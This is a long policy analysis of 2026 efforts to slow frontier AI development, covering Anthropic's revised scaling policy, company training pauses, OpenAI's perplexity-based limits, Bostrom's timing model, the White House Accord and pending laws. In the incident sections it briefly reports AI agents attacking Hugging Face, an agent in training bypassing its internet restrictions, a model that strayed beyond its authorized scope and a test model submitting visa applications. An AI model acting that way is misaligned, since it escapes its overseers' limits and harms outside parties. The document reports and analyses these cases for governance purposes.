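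By contrast, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's counterpart policy, the Preparedness Framework, allows the company to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

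The last condition limits how far OpenAI can follow a careless competitor. But if every company had such a clause, the least careful one would in effect set the standard for the others, which would only have to be slightly more careful. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy has no such condition for a race against a careless competitor, although it requires the company to disclose its reasoning.

### How to read the change

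Critics take the change as proof that companies abandon voluntary limits once they become burdensome. The timing supports them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but that this was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence. It replaced the policy two weeks later. Strictly speaking, Anthropic dropped the promise before it could bind the company, since it said it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels.

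Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the company for officially withdrawing a commitment it wasn't ready to keep rather than silently breaking it. But he objects that people had relied on the promise when making important decisions. In a second post, he describes the new policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". The withdrawal may also make later agreements harder to reach, because a competitor asked to slow down in return for a promise from Anthropic now has a reason to doubt that promise.

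An Anthropic employee replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post, that the company could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. The first point is correct, but the second exaggerates how much the 2023 policy allowed, since its exception covered only an extreme emergency. A footnote added in 2024 came closer to such a warning by allowing Anthropic to consider weakening its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones. Few people who had heard of a promise to pause would have known about the footnote.

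The stronger defence is that a careful company that stops leaves the field to less careful ones. This is a good argument against pausing for much longer than the company's lead, but it doesn't rule out promising a shorter pause. The first of Anthropic's new clauses does promise to delay while it has a significant lead, but only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will "soon" have a comparable model. If American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, that condition will rarely be met.

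The defence also depends on how careful the company is compared with the others, and on whether its presence makes them hurry. In the racing model, three teams that know nothing about anyone's capability each choose a safety level of 0.33 when μ = 1 and e = 1. If one leaves, the other two each choose 0.5. For the third team to reduce the risk by staying, while still winning a third of the time, its safety level would have to exceed 0.83, or two and a half times that of its rivals. So it isn't enough for Anthropic to be somewhat more careful than its competitors, though it may help in ways the model ignores, such as publishing safety methods that others use.

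Anthropic had no obligation to delay its next model in November, so dropping the promise has not stopped it from slowing down. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He adds that if Anthropic came to believe it was impossible to build AI safely, "we would stop". Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find this out. Amodei's promise is also much harder to trigger than the 2023 one, which required a pause if safeguards were missing.

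## The 2026 attempt to slow down together

A company that slows down alone loses ground to competitors that don't, so during 2026 people across the industry began to look for a way to slow down together. By December several companies had delayed something, but each had decided on its own, and they had no agreement on pace.

### The letter and the September essay

In July more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they asked the US government to back an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI research, in case anyone needs them, but did not ask for a slowdown yet. The signatories included five Anthropic founders, including Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

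Their published comments show how much they disagreed. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to design the mechanisms themselves before the government stepped in.

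They also had very different speeds in mind. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Dean Ball, who wanted a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". Drake Thomas of Anthropic, who put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40%, wanted time to develop much better methods of seeing inside models, let outside auditors gain experience, and build protection against biological attacks. Ball's preferred pace might leave hardly any time for that work.

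Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called on companies on 12 September to slow capability gains whenever safeguards can't keep up. Business Standard reports that he saw little sense in slowing down in 2023, when models were too weak to act coherently as agents or to deceive anyone seriously. He now thought researchers had real failures to study. He warned that without enough safeguards, AI could direct swarms of agents able to take over large parts of the internet within six to twelve months. He wanted evaluators inside every company, joint control of the pace by industry and democratic governments, and coordination with China. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, which it could do alone.

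Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay. In July, Hassabis had proposed an industry standards body that would test models before release and might eventually coordinate a slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg was the main exception. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, he implied that the industry didn't need to slow down as a whole, and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model. That autumn, the other companies acted more in line with his view than with Amodei's.

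### What the companies delayed

| Slowdown | Trigger | What stopped | Length | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that GPT-6 Astra might have critical hacking ability | Some late-stage training, and the largest planned training run | Two weeks; until 28 August for the large run | The release of Astra, which began on 3 September |
| OpenAI, September | An agent in training got around its internet restrictions | Training, testing and tool use of the most capable models | Unclear | Less capable models |
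| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope | Its release, planned for October | Indefinite | GPT-6 Astra, already released |
| Anthropic, next model | No incident; to improve security and alignment | Pretraining, the initial stage of training | November to January, at least six weeks | Research with existing models |
| Anthropic, releases | Detection of misuse not good enough | General release of new frontier models | Until detection improves | Use inside the company |

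OpenAI gives the dates of its August measures in *Path to Astra*. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* describes the September incident, in which an agent bypassed a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the training pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI researchers had raised the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra.

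It isn't clear whether OpenAI's September pause has ended. The company had said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as writing on 30 November that the company had paused "at a real competitive cost", but gives no end date. A graph that OpenAI published on 22 November includes GPT-6.2 and a further internal model, but the company could have trained both before the pause.

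Competitors kept releasing models in the meantime. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, although Hassabis had endorsed Amodei's call. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, probably after its own training delay had begun.

Outsiders can't easily check that delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the critical newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the day training starts. The best evidence is the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, in which the company told investors on 26 October that it had chosen to delay pretraining by more than a month. Because a false statement there would carry legal risk, the newsletter accepts that Anthropic moved something in its schedule.

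Six weeks is 6% to 12% of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. Anthropic can also keep improving its training methods while it waits, so the next model may be less than six weeks late, or late but stronger.

### Anthropic's waiting period

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to make later models more capable, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The wait, which doesn't apply to safety research, gives people time to study the model before it helps build its successor. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier laboratory to wait 60 to 90 days, and to let a qualified agency extend the period.

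He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. It slows development only a little today but would slow it much more during takeoff. Suppose each generation of models must help build the next, and building one takes 60 days. A 14-day wait lengthens the cycle to 74 days, so the company produces about a fifth fewer generations per year. If AI later cuts those 60 days to one, the same wait makes the cycle 15 times as long. A 90-day wait would then allow about four generations a year instead of 365.

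In practice the limit is weaker than that, because older models can continue doing capability research during the wait. Two weeks is also short for testing. If each test takes three days and depends on the result of the one before, evaluators can finish only four, whereas 90 days would allow 30.

Anthropic itself decides which models advance the frontier and which research counts as safety work. Safety work can be hard to separate from capabilities work. For example, a study of why a model loses track of long tasks could make it safer or more capable. A law would move these decisions to an agency, which would need staff who can tell the difference.

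### OpenAI's limits and perplexity

Altman and Brockman published their proposal the same day. They want the laboratories to agree on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. According to Constantin, Altman and Brockman don't say where that threshold should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

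As one yardstick they suggest perplexity, which Pachocki had put forward on 22 November. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its perplexity on a text is low if it gave high probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. If those probabilities were p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N)

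Suppose a model gave the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25. The model's perplexity on the text is 2.7, so on average it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave the same tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 has a perplexity of 2.2. The natural logarithms of these perplexities are 1.0 and 0.8. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports log-perplexities close to this range, with about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models.

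Pachocki thinks new abilities emerge as this number falls. OpenAI's models began solving long-standing mathematical problems after an upgrade to a model at about 0.76, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. He expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know which. Developers could agree to stop at 0.70 until they had, for example, a successor to today's monitoring of written reasoning, but they would be choosing that limit without knowing what danger models below it would pose.

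Perplexity has an advantage over a limit on computing power. A METR employee, speaking for himself, told his followers that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. A limit on computing power wouldn't capture those gains, but perplexity would reflect them if they improved pretraining.

Comparing models from different laboratories is harder because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a certain word a probability of 0.04. One treats the word as a single token, so its perplexity is 1/0.04 = 25. The other splits it into two tokens with probabilities of 0.2 each, so its perplexity is 5, even though both models predicted the word equally well. Lambert, in *Perplexity of a probability distribution*, warns against comparing models with different vocabularies for this reason.

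Measuring per character instead of per token would remove that problem, but the laboratories would also have to test on the same text. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI's scores come from a fixed sample of its own code. That sample may suit OpenAI's models better than a competitor's. A public text wouldn't work for long, because models could memorize it in training. An outside body might have to keep a secret text and run every model on it.

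The more serious weakness is that perplexity measures only pretraining. Pachocki concedes in the list of problems printed in Mint's *Explained* that letting a model reason step by step makes it far more capable without reducing its perplexity. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, score about the same. Over roughly that period, METR's time horizon for leading models rose from 3.5 minutes to about five hours. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's score would have permitted nearly all of that progress.

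Lower perplexity doesn't guarantee better answers. Suppose one model gives the right option a probability of 0.6 on each of ten yes-or-no questions. It gets all ten right, with a perplexity of 1.67. Another gives the right option 0.9 on nine questions and 0.4 on the tenth, which it gets wrong, but its perplexity is only 1.2. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves more generally that a more confident model must also be sufficiently more accurate for perplexity to favour it.

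Pachocki proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Perplexity could serve as one tripwire among several, since a sudden fall would indicate that pretraining had improved sharply, but a model could still be unsafe if its score held steady.

### What an agreement still needs

Even with a shared measure, companies would need a way to verify each other's results. An inspector checking a waiting period has to know when training finished and what the model did afterwards, which requires access to internal records. Embedded evaluators could look at those records at Anthropic, but any company that gave inspectors less access would weaken the agreement.

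An agreement would also have no enforcer. President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax" two days after Amodei's September essay, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress couldn't rush legislation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). At least one bill in Congress would let the commerce secretary suspend dangerous development, but until a bill like it passes, a company that breaks an agreement mainly risks its reputation.

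Antitrust law is another obstacle, because competitors who agree to hold back products can break it even if their motives are good. This is one reason companies find it easier to slow down separately, and it complicates Schulman's hope that they will design the mechanisms before the government acts. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, suggests a consortium modelled on section 708 of the Defense Production Act. Narrow antitrust exemptions would let the companies share safety practices, pay for outside evaluation and enforce coordinated delays. This would solve the legal problem and part of the enforcement problem, but only within the United States.

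### When a delay is worth having

Waiting reduces risk only if people use the time well, and those who die during the delay miss the longer lives that superintelligence might have given them. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, weighs this loss against the reduction in risk by counting the expected years of life of people already alive. He assumes they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and 1,400 with a safe one that cures ageing. In his model, each year of safety work reduces the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at launch by a constant fraction g.

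In his basic model, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400 are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and r = −ln(1 − g). If the risk starts at 20%, the formula gives the following waits:

| Yearly fall in risk, g | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 20% |
| 10% | 8 months | 19% |
| 30% | 3.2 years | 6% |
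| 50% | 2.6 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1% |

The longest waits are in the middle of the table. If safety research hardly advances, people gain little by waiting, and if it advances very fast, they don't need to wait long.

These waits are probably too short even on Bostrom's own terms. The model assumes that 2.5% of people die each year before launch, but his figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to only about 0.75% of the world's population a year. At that rate, the best wait for g = 50% rises from 2.6 years to more than four. He also deliberately leaves out future generations, and counting them would generally favour more caution.

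In Bostrom's more detailed model, a short pause reduces risk more if it comes late in development than if it comes early. Once AGI exists, researchers can test the system itself and use it to help with the research, rather than studying only weaker systems. Bostrom expects weeks or months of very fast progress on safety at that stage, then about a year of fairly fast progress, then diminishing returns. Six weeks of work cuts a 20% risk to about 18.5% if risk is falling at a rate of 50% a year, and to about 15.3% if it is falling at a rate of 90% a year. In some of his scenarios, it is best to reach AGI sooner and then pause.

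By this standard, Anthropic's waiting period is better timed than its pretraining delay, because the waiting period begins when researchers have a new model to study. The 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require would fit within the period when Bostrom expects the fastest progress. The pretraining delay makes more sense for security, which has to be ready before the model exists.

The weakness of a late pause is that somebody must be willing and able to stop when stopping means giving up the most, as in *AI 2027*. Bostrom summarizes his advice as "Swift to harbor, slow to berth", which is dangerous if nobody has built the tools for slowing down beforehand. Even people who want to use those tools later therefore have reason to support the July letter's request for them now.

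A badly designed pause can leave people less safe than no pause. If it comes too early and nothing seems to happen, people may refuse to pause again when it matters. Work may move to less careful developers, or into military projects if the rules exempt them. Chips and algorithms may keep improving, so AI capabilities could jump when the pause ends. A temporary ban could also become permanent and deprive people of AI's benefits.

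Bostrom considers it relatively attractive for a leading company to pause and use its lead for safety work, because such a pause needs no enforcement and ends when a rival catches up. He adds that current leads are short. A government moratorium could last longer, but it would bring more of the dangers above.

### Who gains from a slowdown

Some critics suspect that the companies want a slowdown for commercial reasons. Maya Mikhailov, who runs the AI company Savvi AI, says in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* that most business customers don't use the newest models. A laboratory could save billions on training and keep selling its existing models. A slowdown might also bring rules that hurt open-weight and Chinese rivals, whose cheaper models undercut the laboratory's prices. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, quoted by Freedom Bunker, says that companies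 with large legal teams would write the rules and shut others out.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's November essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise looks bad for a company claiming to make a sacrifice, but nobody can tell how much of it was due to the essay, because index funds had to buy the stock that day. Tech Trenches notes the index funds' buying even though it is hostile to Anthropic.

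Anthropic also has strong financial reasons to keep going. According to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, it has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the next decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable. Anthropic needs rapid growth to pay those bills, so a long slowdown could hurt it badly.

Whether a joint slowdown would work like a cartel depends on its design. A limit that applies only at the frontier holds back the leaders and lets smaller companies catch up, which a cartel would try to prevent. Requiring expensive licences and audits for every company would protect the leaders. Antitrust exemptions could cover only safety measures, not prices, customers or products below the frontier.

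Other critics say pacing is too weak. In August Senator Bernie Sanders asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause. He quoted Anthropic's 2023 promise to do so, which the company had withdrawn six months earlier. He and Representative Greg Casar now want to ban superintelligence permanently, and Casar repeated that demand in response to Amodei's November essay, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

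Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable because he fears authoritarian states, expects great benefits from AI, and believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz replies that the worry about authoritarian states seems to be about a pause that China doesn't join, and he wants Amodei to say whether he would favour one that included every relevant party. He also thinks America's lead is large enough to allow more caution than Amodei suggests.

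The claim that a pause is infeasible also applies in part to Amodei's own plan, because an enforceable waiting period needs the same inspectors, penalties and access to every frontier laboratory. A pause would be easier to verify in one respect, because inspectors can more easily tell whether a large data centre is idle than which research a model is helping with. But a pause is harder to sustain politically, because the companies and their customers lose much more.

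The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving rejected the idea that companies were trapped in a race. He argued in August that the danger was already great enough to justify one laboratory stopping alone, and that this would make it easier for others to follow. Mowshowitz didn't agree at the time, but said he was much less confident than he had been two weeks before. Little that happened in the autumn supported Irving's argument. Anthropic's delay followed OpenAI's September pause, but Anthropic gave other reasons for the delay, and Google released its four models anyway.

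## Government authority: the White House Accord and the laws around it

A government can order every laboratory in its territory to slow down at once, which no company can do. To use that power well, it has to understand what the laboratories are building, check what they report, and stop dangerous work in time. As of December 2026, the United States government can do very little of this. It has a voluntary agreement with six companies and a task force that is due to report to the president in February.

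### Nationalization and the fear of it

In *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic expected the government to lock down AI companies in late 2026 because officials would by then see AI as decisive for national power. He didn't expect this to slow AI much, since other nuclear powers would still be racing. But he expected research to require security clearances. Companies that had fallen behind would join the main project, sell themselves to it, or probably lose much of their computing power before superintelligence.

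He wanted the takeover to happen before AGI, follow a plan already written, and keep the people who understand safety. Keeping those people may be the hardest part. Jurkovic thinks who stays would depend largely on how much the company's leaders and capability researchers sympathize with safety work, so safety researchers have to win them over beforehand. Security clearances could also exclude people unintentionally. If a clearance takes six months and so does takeoff, a safety researcher who applies on the first day of takeoff will miss all of it.

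The opposing fear is that a government takeover of AI labs would concentrate too much power. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse an order, leak it or resign. A government that owned an obedient superintelligence would need far fewer of them. Nationalization would put the most capable model and the army under the same person's control.

This is a serious objection to nationalization, but it doesn't justify leaving the companies alone, because a chief executive with an obedient superintelligence would be no safer. The objection favours a narrower authority, such as an agency that can stop a training run but can't decide what anyone uses the model for. The Trump administration has so far chosen neither nationalization nor such an agency.

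### What the Accord promises

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the text. Each company promises four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep it from hacking systems in unintended ways;
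- an internal team that makes sure these controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The companies will also meet to agree on standards. According to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

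Including training improves on promises limited to released products, because those promises would not have covered the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

The Accord leaves out most of what would make it binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that it creates no regulatory requirements. None of the four layers obliges a company to stop training, hold back a model or publish what its auditor finds.

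The four layers closely resemble the way listed companies check their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. But financial auditors check a company against accounting standards it didn't write, and since 2002 a public board has inspected the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Under the Accord, the signatories write the standards together, each AI company picks its own auditor, and no equivalent board inspects the auditors.

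Trump has called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody is responsible for enforcing it. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it might be able to pursue a company that publicly promised audits and skipped them. Enforcement this way would be slow and uncertain, and it would punish the false promise without making any model safer.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the signatories met administration officials on 3 December and agreed on dates. By 31 December each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor, and to announce how it will put its controls in place. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by then. The auditors will therefore start work a month before there are standards to audit against.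 They could use that month to help write the standards, but they would then be auditing against standards they had advised on.

### What the Super Intelligence Force has done

On 4 October, Trump announced a federal task force called the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* describes his career in corporate law, financial regulation and national security, and quotes him saying "The risk of not being first is high." The other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. Jurkovic worried that officials would appoint people without the relevant expertise, and none of the leaders comes from a post that is mainly about AI safety. But Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, so he knows how a regulator deals with companies that report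 on themselves.

The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that this began a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle AI, so the deadline is in mid-February. The Force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability".

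The Force's most useful product may be a reporting system. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, writes that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build one that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The Force's leaders warned companies that they wouldn't tolerate late notification, but didn't say what the consequences would be. Participants in the October meeting discussed no new laws or rules, and STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) says the Force is looking for improvements that use existing authorities.

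In November the Justice Department announced its own task force, which will serve as the department's main contact with Clayton's. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, it is meant to protect American AI from misuse by foreign states, criminal organizations and fraudsters, and to advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". This work could help deter theft of model weights, but it has much less to do with supervising the companies.

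### What the binding laws allow

Several governments have passed laws that companies can't simply decline to follow.

| Law | What it gives an authority | From |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, summaries of the risks from internal use; fines of up to $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| EU AI Act, on general-purpose models | Power to demand documents, test models, fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market | August 2026 |
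| New York's RAISE Act | Safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours, a state office that assesses developers; fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits | 2028 |

Lifland and colleagues think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. If so, the Californian, European and New York powers will already be in force, but the Illinois audits will come too late. Jurkovic's February note gave a median of the end of 2029 for AGI, which would leave time for the Illinois audits, but in November he returned to the end of 2027, a few weeks or months too early for them. If "weakly general AI" arrives in August 2028, as the Metaculus forecasters predict, Illinois might have its first audits by then. Under Erdil's median of 2040 or the expert panel's 2050, every power in the table would be in force more than a decade beforehand, and legislators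 would have time to rewrite all of them more than once.

Most of the dates are therefore tolerable even on short timelines. The bigger problem is that the powers are weak. None of the three state laws lets an official stop a training run, and California's largest fine for a violation is about an eightieth of what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train.

The European Commission has the strongest powers, but they apply mainly to models that a company puts on the European market, so they pose little threat to a laboratory in San Francisco that uses a model only for its own research. If the Commission ordered a released model off the market, the laboratory would lose European revenue but could continue developing the next one. California's law goes further on internal use, because it requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their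 own models internally.

Companies can also report only the incidents they have noticed. California gives developers 15 days to report, normally counted from when they discover the incident. OpenAI took nine days to recognize that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face and told the public the next day, so California wouldn't have learned anything sooner because of a reporting deadline.

Companies can also comply without changing much. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. The state can hold Anthropic only to the framework. Mowshowitz takes the separate framework as a sign that a company will file one document for the law and follow another "for real". A milder explanation is that breaking a promise in the framework can lead to a fine, so the company's lawyers have reason to promise less there.

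### How long a law takes

SB 53 took 12 months of preparation from its introduction to the day it took effect, or 23 months counting its author's first attempt. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. Among other things, it would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, Newsom signed it in September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

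The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before general-purpose models were a major concern, and legislators added rules for them later. The Commission gained the power to enforce those rules 63 months after the proposal.

Suppose somebody proposed a new law today and it followed one of these paths. The formula used earlier gives the chance that it takes effect before transformative AI arrives:

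| Path | Months | Median arrival in 18 months | Median arrival in 24 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 alone | 12 | 63% | 97% |
| SB 53, counted from SB 1047 | 23 | 41% | 95% |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 63 | 9% | 86% |

A legislature that wants a reporting law can probably enact one within a year. No American example shows how long it would take to establish a power to halt development. California's legislature has passed a bill closer to that only once, and the governor vetoed it. An authority also has to hire people who understand the models before it can use a new power well, and the laboratories pay such people far more than governments do.

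California's legislative calendar is a problem for Jurkovic's plan, which relies on the state to force a slowdown between May and November 2027. A bill signed in autumn 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. The legislature can make an urgent bill effective immediately, but only with a two-thirds majority in both houses. An executive order would be faster but could do much less than a law.

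Passing a law doesn't guarantee that it will have any effect, either. Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024, then replaced it in May 2026, before any court had ruled on suits from xAI and the Justice Department. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) quotes the Electronic Privacy Information Center as saying the replacement removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

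### Amodei's principles and the bills in Congress

In the first days of June 2026, the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI, Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan released a draft bill, and OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines the blueprint provision by provision for Congress.

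In his November essay, Amodei outlined federal legislation based on five principles. The first three would give outsiders better information about AI companies by requiring the companies to assess the risks of their models, submit them to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The Accord already provides for some of that, though an auditor whom a company hires to check its controls may see much less than an evaluator with an employee's access. Only the last two principles would slow AI development, one by limiting the speed of recursive self-improvement and the other by pacing frontier development as a whole. The speed limit is the waiting period of 60 to 90 days described above, and neither the Accord nor the state laws in the table contain anything like it.

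Mowshowitz supports the first three principles but doubts they would have much effect. A risk assessment is only as good as whoever decides what it must contain and whether it is adequate. He doesn't know how to specify one that would be hard for xAI or Meta to game, or for Anthropic if it chose to. The major laboratories already test their models before release, so a law requiring testing changes little unless a bad result has consequences. He also thinks the companies have not fully given evaluators the employee-like access they promised, because they have trade secrets to protect.

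Amodei wants companies that comply with his proposed law to remain open to lawsuits if they fail to take reasonable care. Lawsuits alone wouldn't be enough, because a company can't pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns, and nobody would be left to sue after the worst catastrophes.

The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and deals with risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

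Most of the argument since then has been about preemption, where a federal law overrides state laws. The industry has long wanted this. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". According to a machine-written summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), that framework would create no new regulatory bodies.

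Companies do have a case for a single standard. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025 and that 131 became law. The group estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but that figure depends on its own assumptions about how much faster businesses would adopt AI. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), the group's president, Matt Schruers, adds that conflicting state rules fall hardest on small companies. His argument is stronger for consumer products than for the FRONTIER Act, since no small company trains a model with 10²⁶ operations.

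On the same panel, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a three-year ban on state AI rules. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said. If the median arrival of transformative AI is 18 months away, there is a 75% chance that it arrives during the ban. If the median is 24 years away, the chance is about 8%. Fiefia would still leave catastrophic risks, which matter most here, to the federal government.

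On 19 November, Trahan proposed a compromise she calls "floor preemption". States could keep laws that protect people more than the federal law does, but the federal law would override weaker ones. Amodei also wants a federal law to be mainly a floor, and Mowshowitz agrees on frontier models. Deciding which law protects people more would be difficult. If a state requires a yearly audit by an auditor the state chooses, and the federal law requires quarterly audits by an auditor the company chooses, either law could be called stricter. Laboratories might build several more generations of models before a court settled the question.

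The FRONTIER Act will have to start again in January, because bills lapse when a new Congress meets. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 in November, and will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. But Trump can veto whatever Congress passes, and even if every Democrat voted to override him, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring sees bipartisan interest in several ideas, including mandatory kill switches, but considers the timing of any law uncertain.

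### Whether a shock would speed things up

All these preparation times come from ordinary politics. The president signed the Patriot Act within 45 days of the September 2001 attacks, and a bad enough AI incident might lead to a law just as quickly.

Some of this year's evidence supports that. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Six companies signed the Accord 70 days later, and the Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter 16 days after that. If the companies meet their December deadline, they will all have outside auditors within about five and a half months of the disclosure. The administration did all this before any disaster, even though it had wanted as little regulation as possible. Other incidents and the election campaign surely contributed.

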